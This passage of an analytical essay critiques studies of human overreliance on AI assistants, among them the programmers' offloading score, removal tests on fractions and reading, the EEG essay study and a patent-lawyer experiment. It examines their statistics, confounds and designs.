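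People who checked a sample of the estimated steps rated over 85% of them plausible. The researchers also compared estimated workflows with recordings of people doing four short programming tasks. The estimates resembled recordings of the same task more than recordings of the other tasks. These results are good evidence that the model describes the right kind of work, but the score depends only on how many steps the model lists, and it could divide the same work into five steps or ten.

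### A test on 40 programmers

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score by putting people under time pressure, which earlier research had found increases reliance on tools. They hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
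| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of AI code retained | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The researchers conclude that the offloading score detects reliance better than existing measures, such as the share of AI code, because those measures didn't differ significantly between the groups. With 20 people per group, this is thin evidence. The share of AI code nearly tripled under time pressure, and a few more participants might have made that increase significant too. A p-value of 0.018 for one measure and 0.072 for another doesn't show that the first measure is better.

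The paper also reports that the time limit correlated more strongly with the offloading score (0.37) than with the share of AI code (0.17). The 0.17 looks too low, because with two groups of 20, a p-value of 0.072 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. That would make the difference between the two correlations much smaller.

The share of steps that involved AI did almost as well as the offloading score, and it requires no guess about what people would have done without AI. Together, these shares and the published scores imply that the model replaced each AI-assisted step with roughly six human ones. If it had replaced each with three, the scores would have been about 0.25 and 0.16. The one-hour group would still have had the higher score, but a fixed cut-off for overreliance, as Padmakumar and colleagues propose, would have classified people differently.

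The researchers based that cut-off on how well the developers understood their finished code. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between the score and understanding was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of fairly heavy users who understood their code well. They had identified this cluster by its distance from the general trend, so leaving it out was bound to make the trend look stronger.

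The experiment involved no prose writing. Some of a programmer's work is visible on screen, such as running code or searching for an error message, but an essayist may decide to write about an aunt instead of a restaurant without touching the keyboard. Writers also plan differently, so an "average user" may resemble few of them. An experiment with a no-AI baseline could at least check the estimate by counting the steps people take when they do the same writing task alone.

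### Taking the assistant away

In a removal test, one group works with an assistant for a while and another works without it. Both groups then do the same task without the assistant. Researchers can therefore observe what people do without AI instead of using a model to estimate it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used this design in three short experiments with 1,222 people. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve or skip.

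| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. This removed 43 of 163 controls and only 6 of 191 people with AI, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the remaining AI users. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before providing the AI, and they gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions that was also taken away later. The gap between the groups shrank from 17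 percentage points to 6.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the controls. Neither of these last two groups used AI, so it can't explain the difference between them. People who choose to ask for answers may likewise differ from those who ask for hints, in ways that didn't show up on three easy test problems.

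### Essays after ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with a chatbot, one with a search engine and one with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Most participants were students from five universities around Boston, according to The Decoder, and they had 20 minutes for each essay.

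For the first three sessions of a four-month experiment, each participant either kept the same tool or wrote alone. In a fourth session, with only 18 people, the chatbot users wrote without help and the people who had written alone got the chatbot. The former chatbot users showed weaker connectivity in two EEG frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. In the earlier sessions, chatbot users had struggled to quote their own essays and had felt the least ownership of them.

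The swap makes the fourth session a poor removal test. Everyone who had previously written alone now had a chatbot, so the former chatbot users could not be compared with a group still writing alone. Comparing them with people who wrote unaided in earlier sessions mixes the effect of past chatbot use with other changes, such as the fact that people in the fourth session had seen the essay prompts before. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that this familiarity could have affected both the writing and the brain activity. They suggest adding groups that keep the same tool on a familiar prompt.

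Stanković and colleagues also calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, about 100 would be enough, still almost twice as many as took part in the first three sessions.

Some of the results are unclear. The paper reports in one place that the former chatbot users quoted their fourth essays more accurately than the people who had just received the chatbot, and in another place the opposite. The EEG analysis counts connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean that a group's brain activity was weaker overall. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using the chatbot made people perform worse.

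Asking writers to quote their essays is also an odd way to measure lost ability. A writer may forget a pasted paragraph, as they might forget someone else's, and still be able to write a good one alone. Kosmyna has warned against overinterpreting the study. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she says it found "no stupidity, no brain on vacation" and can't show whether habitual use changes how people think.

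### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 90 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to use an AI writing tool for three months and 43 to work without one. Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, describes the tasks. After 10 days and again after 90, everyone drafted parts of a patent application, and the AI group could use the tool. At 90 days, everyone also redlined a faulty draft, marking it up with corrections, without AI. Patent attorneys who didn't know which group a lawyer was in scored the work.

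| Task | AI group's tool | AI group compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Allowed | 0.34 standard deviations better |
| Drafting, day 90 | Allowed | 0.38 standard deviations better |
| Redlining, day 90, senior lawyers | Not allowed | 0.45 standard deviations better |
| Redlining, day 90, junior lawyers | Not allowed | No average difference |

Senior lawyers were those with at least seven years of experience. The drafting gains seemed larger for juniors, though not significantly so. Once the tool was gone, however, juniors showed no average gain. An employer who looked only at the drafts would have thought the juniors were developing fastest.

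The result for juniors rests on very few people. Of the 91 lawyers who completed the redlining task, 24 were juniors, and only 7 of those were controls, according to a Korean summary of the paper (Park, 2026, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*). A rough calculation from these group sizes gives a margin of error of about ±0.9 standard deviations, so the experiment would probably have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. Even for the seniors, with about 45 AI users and 22 controls, the same calculation gives a margin of about half a standard deviation, although a statistical model that accounts for differences between firms could be more precise.

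Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, emphasises that the juniors had both more strong scores and more low ones. But the control group had only seven lawyers, too few to show the normal spread of scores. The scoring was also noisy, since the two attorneys who rated each piece of work agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.47 to 0.59).

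Autor and colleagues planned to include redlining in both rounds of tasks, according to their preregistration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). This would have made the unaided results easier to interpret. The final experiment included redlining only at 90 days, so there is no earlier redlining score for each lawyer. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but with only seven lawyers in the control group, a couple of unusually good lawyers could change the result.

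Redlining is also a different skill from drafting. The AI group used the tool for both drafting tasks, so the experiment can't show whether these lawyers could still draft as well alone. In the redlining task, the faulty document was AI-generated. Lawyers who had spent three months reading a tool's output may have learned to spot the mistakes in such text. That would help them on this task, but perhaps less on a colleague's draft.

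Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool, and that the firms did patent work for Google. Six of the seven researchers worked at Google. The attorneys who scored the work came from an independent firm, which reduces the risk that these ties affected the scores.

The better redlining among senior lawyers at least shows that a removal test doesn't always show harm. *Coach not crutch* (2025) likewise concludes that AI assistance can improve skills.

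### What a lower score can mean

Suppose students write four essays with an assistant and a fifth alone, and the fifth scores 60 out of 100. Other students write all five alone, and their fifth essay scores 70. This ten-point gap could arise even if the assistant's users lost no skill. If both groups would have scored 60 at the start, the assistant's users stayed at that level while the others improved by practising.

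A test before the experiment would show whether students who used the assistant lost skill or only missed practice. So would a third group that spends the same time on something other than writing. If the assistant group and the third group both score 60 at the end, using the assistant was no worse than not practising. If the third group scores 65, the assistant did some harm of its own. For a teacher, missed practice may be just as bad as lost skill, but the remedy is different. A student who has missed practice needs to write some essays without the assistant, but may not have to give it up for the rest.

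The two groups also practised different things. The first group practised writing prompts and checking drafts, while the second practised writing unaided, which is what the test required. The first group's fifth essay may be worse simply because they aren't used to starting from an empty page. Researchers could ask for several unaided essays in a row to see how quickly the gap closes, since a gap that disappears by the second essay is hardly a loss of skill.

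People may also stop trying. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and those who had used AI skipped more. Counting only the problems people attempted reduces the gap in solved problems from 17 percentage points to about 12 in the first experiment, from 6 to 4 in the second, and from 13 to 7 in the reading experiment. Motivation could explain some of the remaining gap, because people can attempt a problem half-heartedly. Paying for correct answers in the final part would help distinguish lost effort from lost skill, since a bonus is unlikely to restore a skill in a few minutes.

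Surprise may also affect performance when the assistant is removed without warning. Someone who has just got used to asking GPT-5 for answers may be annoyed, or may spend the next problem looking for the sidebar. Liu and colleagues tried to account for this by also removing a sidebar from the control group, but that sidebar held only a few solutions participants had already seen, so losing it was a much smaller shock. They also changed the exclusion rule in the same experiment, so we can't tell from the smaller gap between the groups how much surprise had contributed. Telling half the participants in advance that the assistant would disappear would measure the effect of surprise. Participants also took the test immediately, so testing them again a week later would show whether any effect outlasts the annoyance.

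A loss of skill, even a lasting one, counts as overreliance only if the writer needs the skill. Patent lawyers do, because the US Patent and Trademark Office holds them responsible for the accuracy of what they file, including any text an AI tool wrote.
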